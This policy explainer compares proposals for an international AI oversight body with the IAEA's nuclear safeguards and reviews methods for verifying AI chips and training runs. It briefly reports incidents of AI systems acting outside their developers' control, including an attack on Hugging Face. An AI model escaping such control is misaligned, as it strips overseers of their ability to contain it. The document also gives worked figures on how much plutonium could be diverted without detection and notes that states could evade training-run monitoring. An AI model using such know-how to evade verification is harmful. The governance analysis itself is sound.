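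Those thresholds remain undefined. The call is not binding and does not create an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It combines several levels of oversight. Governments could begin sharing incident reports quite soon, but verification would have to wait for the new institution.

At launch, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries, because two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission. Press accounts often give the number of countries as 22 or more. Only five of the 20 belong to the G20: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The Commission's president signed for the EU's executive, so at most six of the G20's 21 members supported the call, and the United States and China were not among them.

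Støre told a Norwegian newspaper that AI companies' concerns had prompted the initiative, and he compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers an IAEA-like body, within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, interprets this concern as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN.

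A few days earlier, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) had made the general case in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspections Belfield also mentions as a precedent.

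On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a narrower proposal about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also say developers should at first keep frontier models "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks, and accept independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Governments could send incident reports to the registry, though G20 members have not yet promised to share such reports with one another.

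Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's argument therefore counts against a powerful new agency more than against containment standards, which exist to prevent engineering failures.

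Others want an international effort to control the speed of AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* discusses an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A company or country that slowed down alone might fall behind, so each would need a way to verify that the others had slowed down too. The Finnish-Norwegian call's signatories ask for testing and oversight, but not for a slowdown.

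Some critics doubt that creating a new body should be the first step. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather the EU and the US government enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission likewise told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address rogue AI systems.

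Domestic enforcement would probably be faster and could reach most of the leading developers. But it would not give the US and Chinese governments any assurance about each other's developers.

### How the proposals compare

The table brings together the main proposals for a new body or regime. Where their authors have not settled a point, it says so.

| Proposal | Members | What it would do | Level of oversight |
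|---|---|---|---|
| G20 coordinating committee (Jelinek and colleagues, 2020) | G20 leaders and selected non-state representatives | Track risks, coordinate policy, prepare agreements | Coordination |
| Authority for superintelligence (OpenAI's leaders, May 2023) | Not settled | Inspect and audit large projects, restrict deployment | Inspection with consequences |
| UN agency (Guterres, June 2023) | UN member states | Not settled | Not settled |
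| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues, 2023) | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Set standards, help apply them, possibly monitor compliance | Common standards, possibly inspection |
| Geotechnology Stability Board (Eurasia Group, August 2023) | National and international authorities, working with companies | Assess weaknesses, coordinate crisis response | Coordination |
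| Arms-control regime (Eurasia Group, August 2023) | United States, China and their largest technology companies | Verify limits on the spread of dangerous AI | Inspection, penalties not settled |
| Treaty with a compliance commission (open letter, October 2023) | States that ratify it | Limit training compute, monitor compliance | Inspection, penalties not settled |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield, 2024) | US allies at first, others later | Certify national rules, audit data centres, bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips | Inspection with consequences |
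| US-led body (OpenAI, May 2026) | United States and others, possibly China | Link AI safety institutes, develop a shared safety framework | Common standards, peer review not settled |
| International institution (Finland and Norway, September 2026) | UN member states | Set standards, enable verification, convene states at capability thresholds | Incident reporting first, possibly inspection later |
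| Containment body (about 400 scientists, October 2026) | Not settled | Set containment standards, keep an incident registry | Incident reporting and common standards |

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology, issues safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, so people who invoke it may have only one of these jobs in mind. OpenAI has cited it as a model first for an authority that could inspect developers and later for a body focused on standards. A government that endorses "an IAEA for AI" may therefore still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. Critics also question how well the nuclear comparison fits AI.

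Of these proposals, only Jelinek and colleagues' would have the G20 operate the body. Guterres and the Nordic leaders look to UN member states, Belfield to safety institutes and AI summits, and OpenAI to a US government agency. The G20 could still help create or support such a body. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former G20 sherpa of the OECD, argues that governments can build a focused institution quickly when they want to, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

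Støre envisions a similar role for the G20. According to DCNews, he would be glad to see the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency take up the subject, because both forums are more focused than the UN. Britain had not signed his call when he said this.

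## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material is not used for weapons?

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically once the fuel is spent. The same kinds of plant also supply civil reactors, which is why most governments never wanted to ban these plants outright. The IAEA checks that the material stays in civil use through declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. Together these are called *safeguards*, and they apply only in states that have agreed to them.

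### Fifty years of construction

The first plan went much further than inspection. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activities, and no state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

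*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) cites scholars who argue that governments could create the IAEA only because the bombing of Japan had led them to agree that the danger was real. The Baruch Plan suggests that such agreement is necessary but not enough. Ten months after Hiroshima, the governments negotiating the plan hardly doubted the danger, but they disagreed about who should disarm first and who could be punished.

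By December 1953, Britain had also tested a bomb, and secrecy was plainly failing. That month, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower made a more limited proposal, under which the nuclear powers would give some of their material to an agency that would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Negotiators approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The agency never stored or supplied much fuel, because countries with uranium preferred to sell it directly to their customers. But the Statute allowed it to inspect the projects it assisted and any others that governments chose to submit. At first, therefore, inspectors checked particular reactors and shipments rather than a country's whole nuclear industry.

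The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) widened the job of IAEA inspectors by requiring each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, on Ireland's initiative, but the NPT did not open for signature until July 1968. It entered into force in March 1970. A committee of governments then took less than a year to draft a model for the *comprehensive safeguards agreement* that each party without nuclear weapons signs with the IAEA. Finland's agreement was the first to enter into force, in February 1972.

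West Germany and Japan did not ratify the NPT until 1975 and 1976, respectively. Their nuclear industries feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would not face the same inspections. Partly to reassure them, the drafters confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

Iraq exposed the weakness of that limit. It had joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those they had been visiting. Inspectors had no access to those buildings during routine inspections, and Iraq's accounts of its declared material had given them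 little reason to ask.

Until then, the agency had mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct, but now it also had to find out whether they were complete. In 1993 its staff began work on a reform, named "Programme 93+2" because they hoped to finish in two years. The Board of Governors approved the result, the model *Additional Protocol*, in May 1997.

A state that adopts the Additional Protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts for enrichment, and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Under what the agency calls complementary access, inspectors can visit places outside the declared facilities, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for other buildings on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material.

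Adopting the protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had it in force on 30 June 2025, and 47 other states with safeguards agreements did not.

Counting from Baruch's speech, it took 11 years to open an agency, almost 24 to bring into force a treaty that obliged most states to accept inspection, and nearly 51 to approve a standard text for inspections beyond what states declared. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) also contrasts the end of the Second World War, when formal commitments were more likely to win support, with today's mixture of formal and informal bodies that overlap and compete. The designers of an AI agency could skip some steps by copying from the IAEA, but that would not settle disputes over who accepts which obligations, which caused most of the delays in the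 nuclear case.

### Why states accepted inspection

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors check that they comply. They received two promises in return. Under Article IV, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and countries that have it should help others to develop it. Under Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.

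Since its founding, the IAEA's principal objective under its Statute has been to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Member states pay for this work every year, and IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) estimates €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026. The agency's programmes include help with cancer treatment, food safety and the detection of animal diseases that can spread to people, so a government that will never build a power reactor can still benefit from membership.

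The second promise has been kept less well. Article VI sets no deadline, and nobody inspects progress toward disarmament. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals, and China is enlarging its own. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this at NPT review conferences for decades, but few have left the treaty, which suggests they also value other parts of the arrangement.

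States accept inspections partly because a government that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours have done so too, and inspectors can tell it more than its own spies might. Accepting inspections also helps states buy nuclear technology. Since 1992, the main exporters have made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supplying reactors and fuel to states without nuclear weapons.

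The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together during the Cold War because each wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. The two rivals could agree on inspections because these mainly affected other countries, and neither had to open its own arsenal to inspectors.

### Safeguards step by step

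A state with a comprehensive agreement first submits a **declaration** of how much nuclear material it has, in what form and where. It then reports each change, such as a delivery of fresh fuel. It also sends the agency the design of every nuclear facility. The agency treats each facility as one or more accounting areas, so that it can narrow a discrepancy down to a particular part of the plant.

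Inspectors compare the design with the building, a step that NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* calls design information verification. An extra pipe in a reprocessing plant, for example, could let an operator draw off plutonium solution before anyone measures it. Inspectors therefore return during a plant's life to check whether the operator has altered it.

Inspectors then **measure** the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and use radiation detectors to identify the contents without opening them. The IAEA used 1,240 such systems in 2022. For more precise measurements, inspectors send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also take environmental samples, usually by wiping equipment or walls with a cloth. If an operator says a plant makes only low-enriched reactor fuel, inspectors need an explanation for even a single particle of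 highly enriched uranium on its walls. In 2023, the IAEA collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples.

The IAEA uses **seals and cameras** to monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A camera might film the pond where a reactor's spent fuel cools, and a seal on a reactor component or a container shows whether anyone has opened it. Some equipment sends data straight to the agency. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

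During inspections, the agency's staff examine the operator's records, repeat some measurements, check the seals and collect camera recordings. Under the standard agreement, they give at least 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. They may also make some visits unannounced. The state's nuclear authority agrees on the practical arrangements with the agency beforehand.

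Analysts then compare the findings with other information, including trade data, scientific papers and satellite images. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023, according to Xinhua. A group of specialists for each state works out every plausible way that state could obtain material for a bomb. The state might secretly divert spent fuel from a declared reactor and reprocess it in a hidden plant, or it might build a secret enrichment plant and use none of its declared material.

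For each route, the IAEA estimates whether the state would need up to two years, two to five years, or longer. To make these estimates comparable, the IAEA defined a model secret plant with standard processing times, with help from experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States. Short routes and sensitive materials receive more inspections. The specialists then choose which measures to use and how often, and several layers of managers review the plan.

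This method replaces much of the older practice of setting inspections by type of facility. Some governments, including Russia's, objected in the 2010s that a plan tailored to each state could reflect political judgements. The IAEA replies that it applies the same technical tests everywhere. By mid-2025 it had used the latest version of the method for 45 states, all with an additional protocol and a clean record. The expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, so the method mainly redirected inspectors towards the material that matters most.

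Finally, the secretariat **reports to the Board of Governors**. The wording of its annual statement varies with the strength of each finding. A finding that no declared material is missing is much weaker than a finding that nothing is hidden. The table shows the agency's conclusions for 2025, as reported by the Egyptian news site Elbalad. The statement discussed Iran separately.

| States | The IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
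|---|---|
| 75 with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 63 others with both | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the search for undeclared material and activities continues |
| 32 with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| 11 with few or no nuclear activities and an outdated agreement | None |
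| The five nuclear-weapon states | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| States with agreements on particular items, such as India and Pakistan | Those items remained in peaceful activities |

Fewer than half of the 190 states under safeguards received the strongest conclusion. The agency has not finished the work needed to rule out hidden weapons programmes in the other states with additional protocols, but it does not suspect them of having any. This work can take years for a country with a large nuclear industry.

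If the secretariat finds a violation, the Board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, as Wasil points out.

### How much missing plutonium matters?

Inspectors cannot chase every gram, so they need to know how large a loss would be dangerous. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The main values are:

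- **Plutonium:** 8 kg
- **Highly enriched uranium** (20% or more uranium-235): 25 kg of uranium-235
- **Low-enriched uranium:** 75 kg of uranium-235, since it would need further enrichment

The amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some physicists think a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less. If they are right, the agency's threshold is too high.

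The IAEA reported 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards in 2022. Much of this is plutonium in spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. Separated plutonium is more urgent because a state could turn it into weapon components sooner. The glossary estimates that this would take about seven to ten days for plutonium metal, compared with one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Under its traditional criteria, the agency therefore aimed to detect diversion of separated plutonium within one month and diversion of spent fuel within three months.

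Accounting for the material is straightforward in principle. For each accounting area and period, inspectors calculate:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The result would be zero if the measurements were perfect and nothing were missing. But no scale or detector is exact, some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, and some leaves with the waste.

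Take a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the amount in doubt after a year is:

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg, and 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

Plutonium for ten bombs could be missing without the books looking unusual. If 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they would raise the alarm only if the books were short by more than about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). If someone stole 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were stolen. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the chance of detection to reach 95%.

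Operators can make losses easier to detect by balancing their material accounts more often. The same plant separates about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% measurement error is less than 7 kg, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a sudden loss of 22 kg. But someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would have 8 kg after a year, and each monthly loss would be far below the measurement error. Better instruments also help, although the agency already expects an uncertainty of about 1% from a modern reprocessing plant.

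Real plants have had discrepancies on this scale. In 2003, Japan acknowledged that about 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant over some 25 years, around 3% of what the plant had separated. Officials later attributed most of the difference to plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed and to errors in the original estimates. Nobody produced evidence of a diversion, but inspectors could not have ruled one out from the accounts alone.

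This is why the agency also relies on seals, cameras and inspectors. To steal plutonium, someone has to open a container, carry the material through a door or send solution down a pipe. A camera can record the movement and a broken seal can reveal the opening, whether the amount is 1 kg or 100 kg, without anyone having to measure the plant's whole output to within a fraction of a per cent.

Seals and cameras preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of the material since it was last measured. If a camera fails or someone removes a seal, the record has a gap and inspectors may have to measure everything again, with the uncertainty that involves. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* gives North Korea, which expelled inspectors in 2009, as a case where the agency lost that record completely.

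The IAEA uses duplicate equipment where measuring nuclear material again would be especially difficult. In the year to June 2025, it approved a double system of seals and surveillance for a dry storage facility in Brazil. Spent fuel in dry storage sits in heavy casks that operators do not want to reopen, and a second independent system makes it less likely that one failure will force them to do so.

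Inspectors still have to visit in person, because a state could tamper with a camera, forge a seal or fill a container with something else before it is sealed. Unannounced visits make such cheating riskier for the state. Equipment at declared plants would not detect a secret plant, so the agency also needs environmental samples, satellite images and the wider access that came with the Additional Protocol.

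### The Board, the inspectors and the budget

Under its Statute, the IAEA is based on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and each sends one delegate to the yearly General Conference. The Board of Governors handles safeguards cases. It has only 35 members and meets five times a year, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

The Statute reserves some of these seats for countries with advanced nuclear industries. Each year, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. In practice, these designations fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with a fixed share for each region. The United States, Russia, China and a few others sit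 on the Board more or less permanently, while most countries serve only when elected.

Every Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the budget needs two-thirds. The Board usually seeks consensus, but it can find against a state even when a major power objects. It did so in June 2025, when it found against Iran although Russia and China voted no. The G20 decides by consensus, so it could not have adopted the same resolution over their objections. Most of the countries with near-permanent Board seats also belong to the G20, so they already accept majority voting on nuclear inspections.

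The agency is small for what it does. Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* reports 350 inspectors, about one in seven of the agency's employees. The agency spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or roughly 41 days per inspector. Much of the remaining work takes place at desks and in laboratories.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 181 | December 2025 | CNN |
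| States with safeguards agreements in force | 191 | June 2025 | IAEA |
| Of these, states with additional protocols | 144 | June 2025 | IAEA |
| Samples collected | Nearly 1,000 | 2025 | Xinhua |
| Regular budget | €442.1 million | 2026 | IAEA |
| Operating budget for nuclear verification | €171.4 million | 2026 | IAEA |

More states have IAEA safeguards agreements than are members of the agency, because a state can join the NPT without joining the IAEA. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, one fewer than the number with agreements. The exception is probably North Korea, which formally has an agreement that inspectors cannot use.

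Verification takes 39% of the IAEA's regular operating budget, the largest share of any programme. Governments that depend on the inspectors' findings have been reluctant to pay for more verification. For 2026 and 2027, member states refused even to adjust the budget for inflation, which the IAEA had put at 3.8% a year. This removed €51 million from the original proposal over two years, while the agency reports that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards are at a record high. The agency also wants to carry out €40.2 million of verification work in 2026 that the regular budget does not cover, so it has to find extra contributions.

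### What the agency cannot inspect

Some gaps come from the agreements that states sign. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends many of the usual procedures. Under the original version, they do not have to submit an initial report on their material, and inspectors have no right to verify anything there. The Board called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text. Twenty years later, 11 states still had the original version. Most are unlikely to start a bomb programme, but Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power plants, gave up its protocol only in 2024.

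At the end of 2024, four states without nuclear weapons had no comprehensive agreement in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. All but South Sudan belong to the NPT and have therefore failed to meet one of its basic duties.

Even where a full agreement applies, inspectors cannot go wherever they like. The agency's authority centres on nuclear material, so its right to examine work that uses none, such as tests of conventional explosives for a warhead, is limited and open to dispute. It can request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it has rarely done so, and the state can refuse. A state may also take material out of routine safeguards to fuel a submarine, because the NPT does not forbid naval reactors. No state without nuclear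 weapons has yet used this exemption, although Australia and Brazil plan to have nuclear-powered submarines. Access can also end at any time. The EU complained to the Board that the agency could no longer verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda Item 5c*).

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. Inspectors there can check only the reactors, material and equipment that each government has placed under safeguards, often because a foreign supplier required it. These safeguards do not cover the three countries' weapons programmes.

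The largest exemption covers the five nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT does not require to accept any safeguards. They accept some under voluntary agreements, in which each government lists civil facilities and the agency chooses a few to inspect. The governments can withdraw material from safeguards, and inspectors have no right to see warheads, weapons laboratories or military stocks. The United States and Russia negotiated separate treaties to check each other's missiles and bombers, and sent their own inspectors.

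The United States and China, the two countries that an agreement on frontier AI would most need to cover, decide for themselves what the IAEA may see.

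## Could AI be inspected as nuclear material is?

Inspectors could count AI chips and visit the data centres that house them, much as IAEA staff count fuel assemblies and visit reactors. A model's other inputs are information, which inspectors cannot weigh or detect by its radiation as they can nuclear material. They would therefore have to learn most of what they want to know from the hardware, or rely on developers to show them the rest.

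### What there is to inspect

Training a model takes chips, data and methods, and produces model weights. The table compares each of these with fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium).

| | Is it scarce? | Can an inspector find and measure it? | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes. Few plants can make it. | Yes, by weight, radiation and traces on surfaces | No |
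| Chips and data centres | Yes, for now. Few factories make advanced chips. | Yes, by counting chips and metering power | Not without an advanced chip factory |
| Training data | Mostly not. Much of it comes from the public internet. | Only if the developer hands it over | Yes |
| Methods | Not once researchers publish them | No | Yes |
| Model weights | Only while the developer keeps them secret | Only if the developer gives access | Yes, as a file |

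Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

However, an inspector learns less from finding a chip than from finding plutonium. The same chip can train a frontier model one week and simulate the climate the next, and an inspector cannot distinguish the two with a power meter alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders would miss a smuggled shipment. A finished computation also leaves no residue. IAEA staff can find a particle of enriched uranium long after someone has moved the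 rest, but an AI inspector who arrives after a training run has only the records that somebody kept.

Critics of the nuclear comparison focus on the items in the table that consist of information. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that controlling plutonium and enriched uranium works because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without them and even tiny traces can be detected. AI is software with uses throughout society, so they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to contain. They would rather copy drug regulators, which allow products to be released in stages after audits and risk assessments, and set up an international panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

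Their argument is convincing for weights and methods, but it gives little attention to hardware. They accept that training can require supercomputers, which most later proposals call for inspecting. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Although the attack on Hugging Face three years later was not a catastrophe, it makes the concern about AI systems acting outside their developers' control harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

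*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists further differences that critics raise, including the large role of private developers, the speed of change, and disagreement about the risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Her review doesn't show how many experts accept the comparison, because it excludes works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

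### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She did this for both model development and compute. She sorted the tools by where their information comes from: the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and information that one state provides about another. She left aside the question of whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

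She then assessed each tool for four kinds of feasibility:

- **technical:** how complex it would be to put in place
- **institutional:** whether it needs several governments or one party could build it alone
- **political:** who would be interested, willing and able to use it
- **temporal:** whether it could work within about a year or would take many years

Krawec discusses three tools at length and rates them very differently. She gives her highest rating to an AI counterpart of the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then check the entries. A version for AI could follow model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

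Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium concentrate. AI developers similarly publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec would like them to add incident reports and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. She accepts that such reporting depends on developers' goodwill, although the threat of legislation might encourage it.

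Krawec gives her lowest rating of the three to a counterpart of the physical inventory, the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit. A data centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment and send the list confidentially to an international authority. This would be the most useful of the three for enforcing an agreement. She rates it low because no authority exists that could demand such a list, rather than because chips are hard to count.

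The ratings are Krawec's own judgements, and they partly reflect how little cooperation each tool needs from developers. A public database needs none, but it would contain only information that was already public. Krawec therefore recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements so that they can be compared, which is how the IAEA finds discrepancies.

She also proposes an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI, which is part of the OECD. This is probably the easiest of her suggestions for the G20 to support, since its ministers have already encouraged work on measuring AI.

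### An AI inspection in four steps

An inspection regime would register chips and data centres, have developers declare large training runs, check those declarations and test the resulting models. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods that could help and sorted them by readiness. "Deployable" methods have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

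| Step | Method | Readiness in April 2026, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Register | Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term |
| Declare | Reporting training runs above a compute threshold | Deployable |
| Check | Visits to data centres, rough monitoring of power use | Deployable |
| Check | Recognising AI training when the operator tries to hide it | Near-term |
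| Check | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Test | Evaluating models before release | Not rated, but governments already do it |

Registration would start at the factory, with unique chip identities like those Belfield proposes. A server could then check that a chip stays in its declared data centre by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

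Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the facilities for only 15% of all 20.2 million chips, but it was looking only for large sites, so a government with intelligence services could probably find many more.

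Governments mainly need a law to require declarations from AI developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has to assess the risks and report serious incidents. But these rules, like the US reporting requirement that Trump revoked, rely on the developer's own figures. Ansari found no independent technical system for checking those figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

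Checking the declarations is the hardest step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two questions, whether the declared work happened as described and whether any large undeclared work took place. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describes six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

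An inspector could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data came next. The inspector picks a stretch of the run, repeats it on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Sensors in the data centre help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Researchers have not yet shown that this can work securely and cheaply at the scale of a frontier training run.

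Baker and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation RAND, found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The paper had not been peer reviewed. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation talks.

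*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. The two papers differ less than they seem to, because human inspectors could start work quickly, but the instruments that would let them confirm compliance while seeing less need years of development.

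Some of those instruments have been tested in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published in November, used recordings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, to check what the chip was doing. The recordings include training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users' requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a data centre's traffic for later checks, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

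Other researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals. According to Ansari, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. No one has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

Chips that count their own operations would give stronger evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years and getting enough of them into use another four years, so they could not provide this evidence until late 2031 at the earliest. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such features, but Ansari estimates that this concentration could fade between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, and the readiness ratings come from one author's reading of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may be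 further ahead.

Ansari thinks the hardware would not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering left evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that they switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. This would work technically, but few governments would accept it for data centres their economies depend on.

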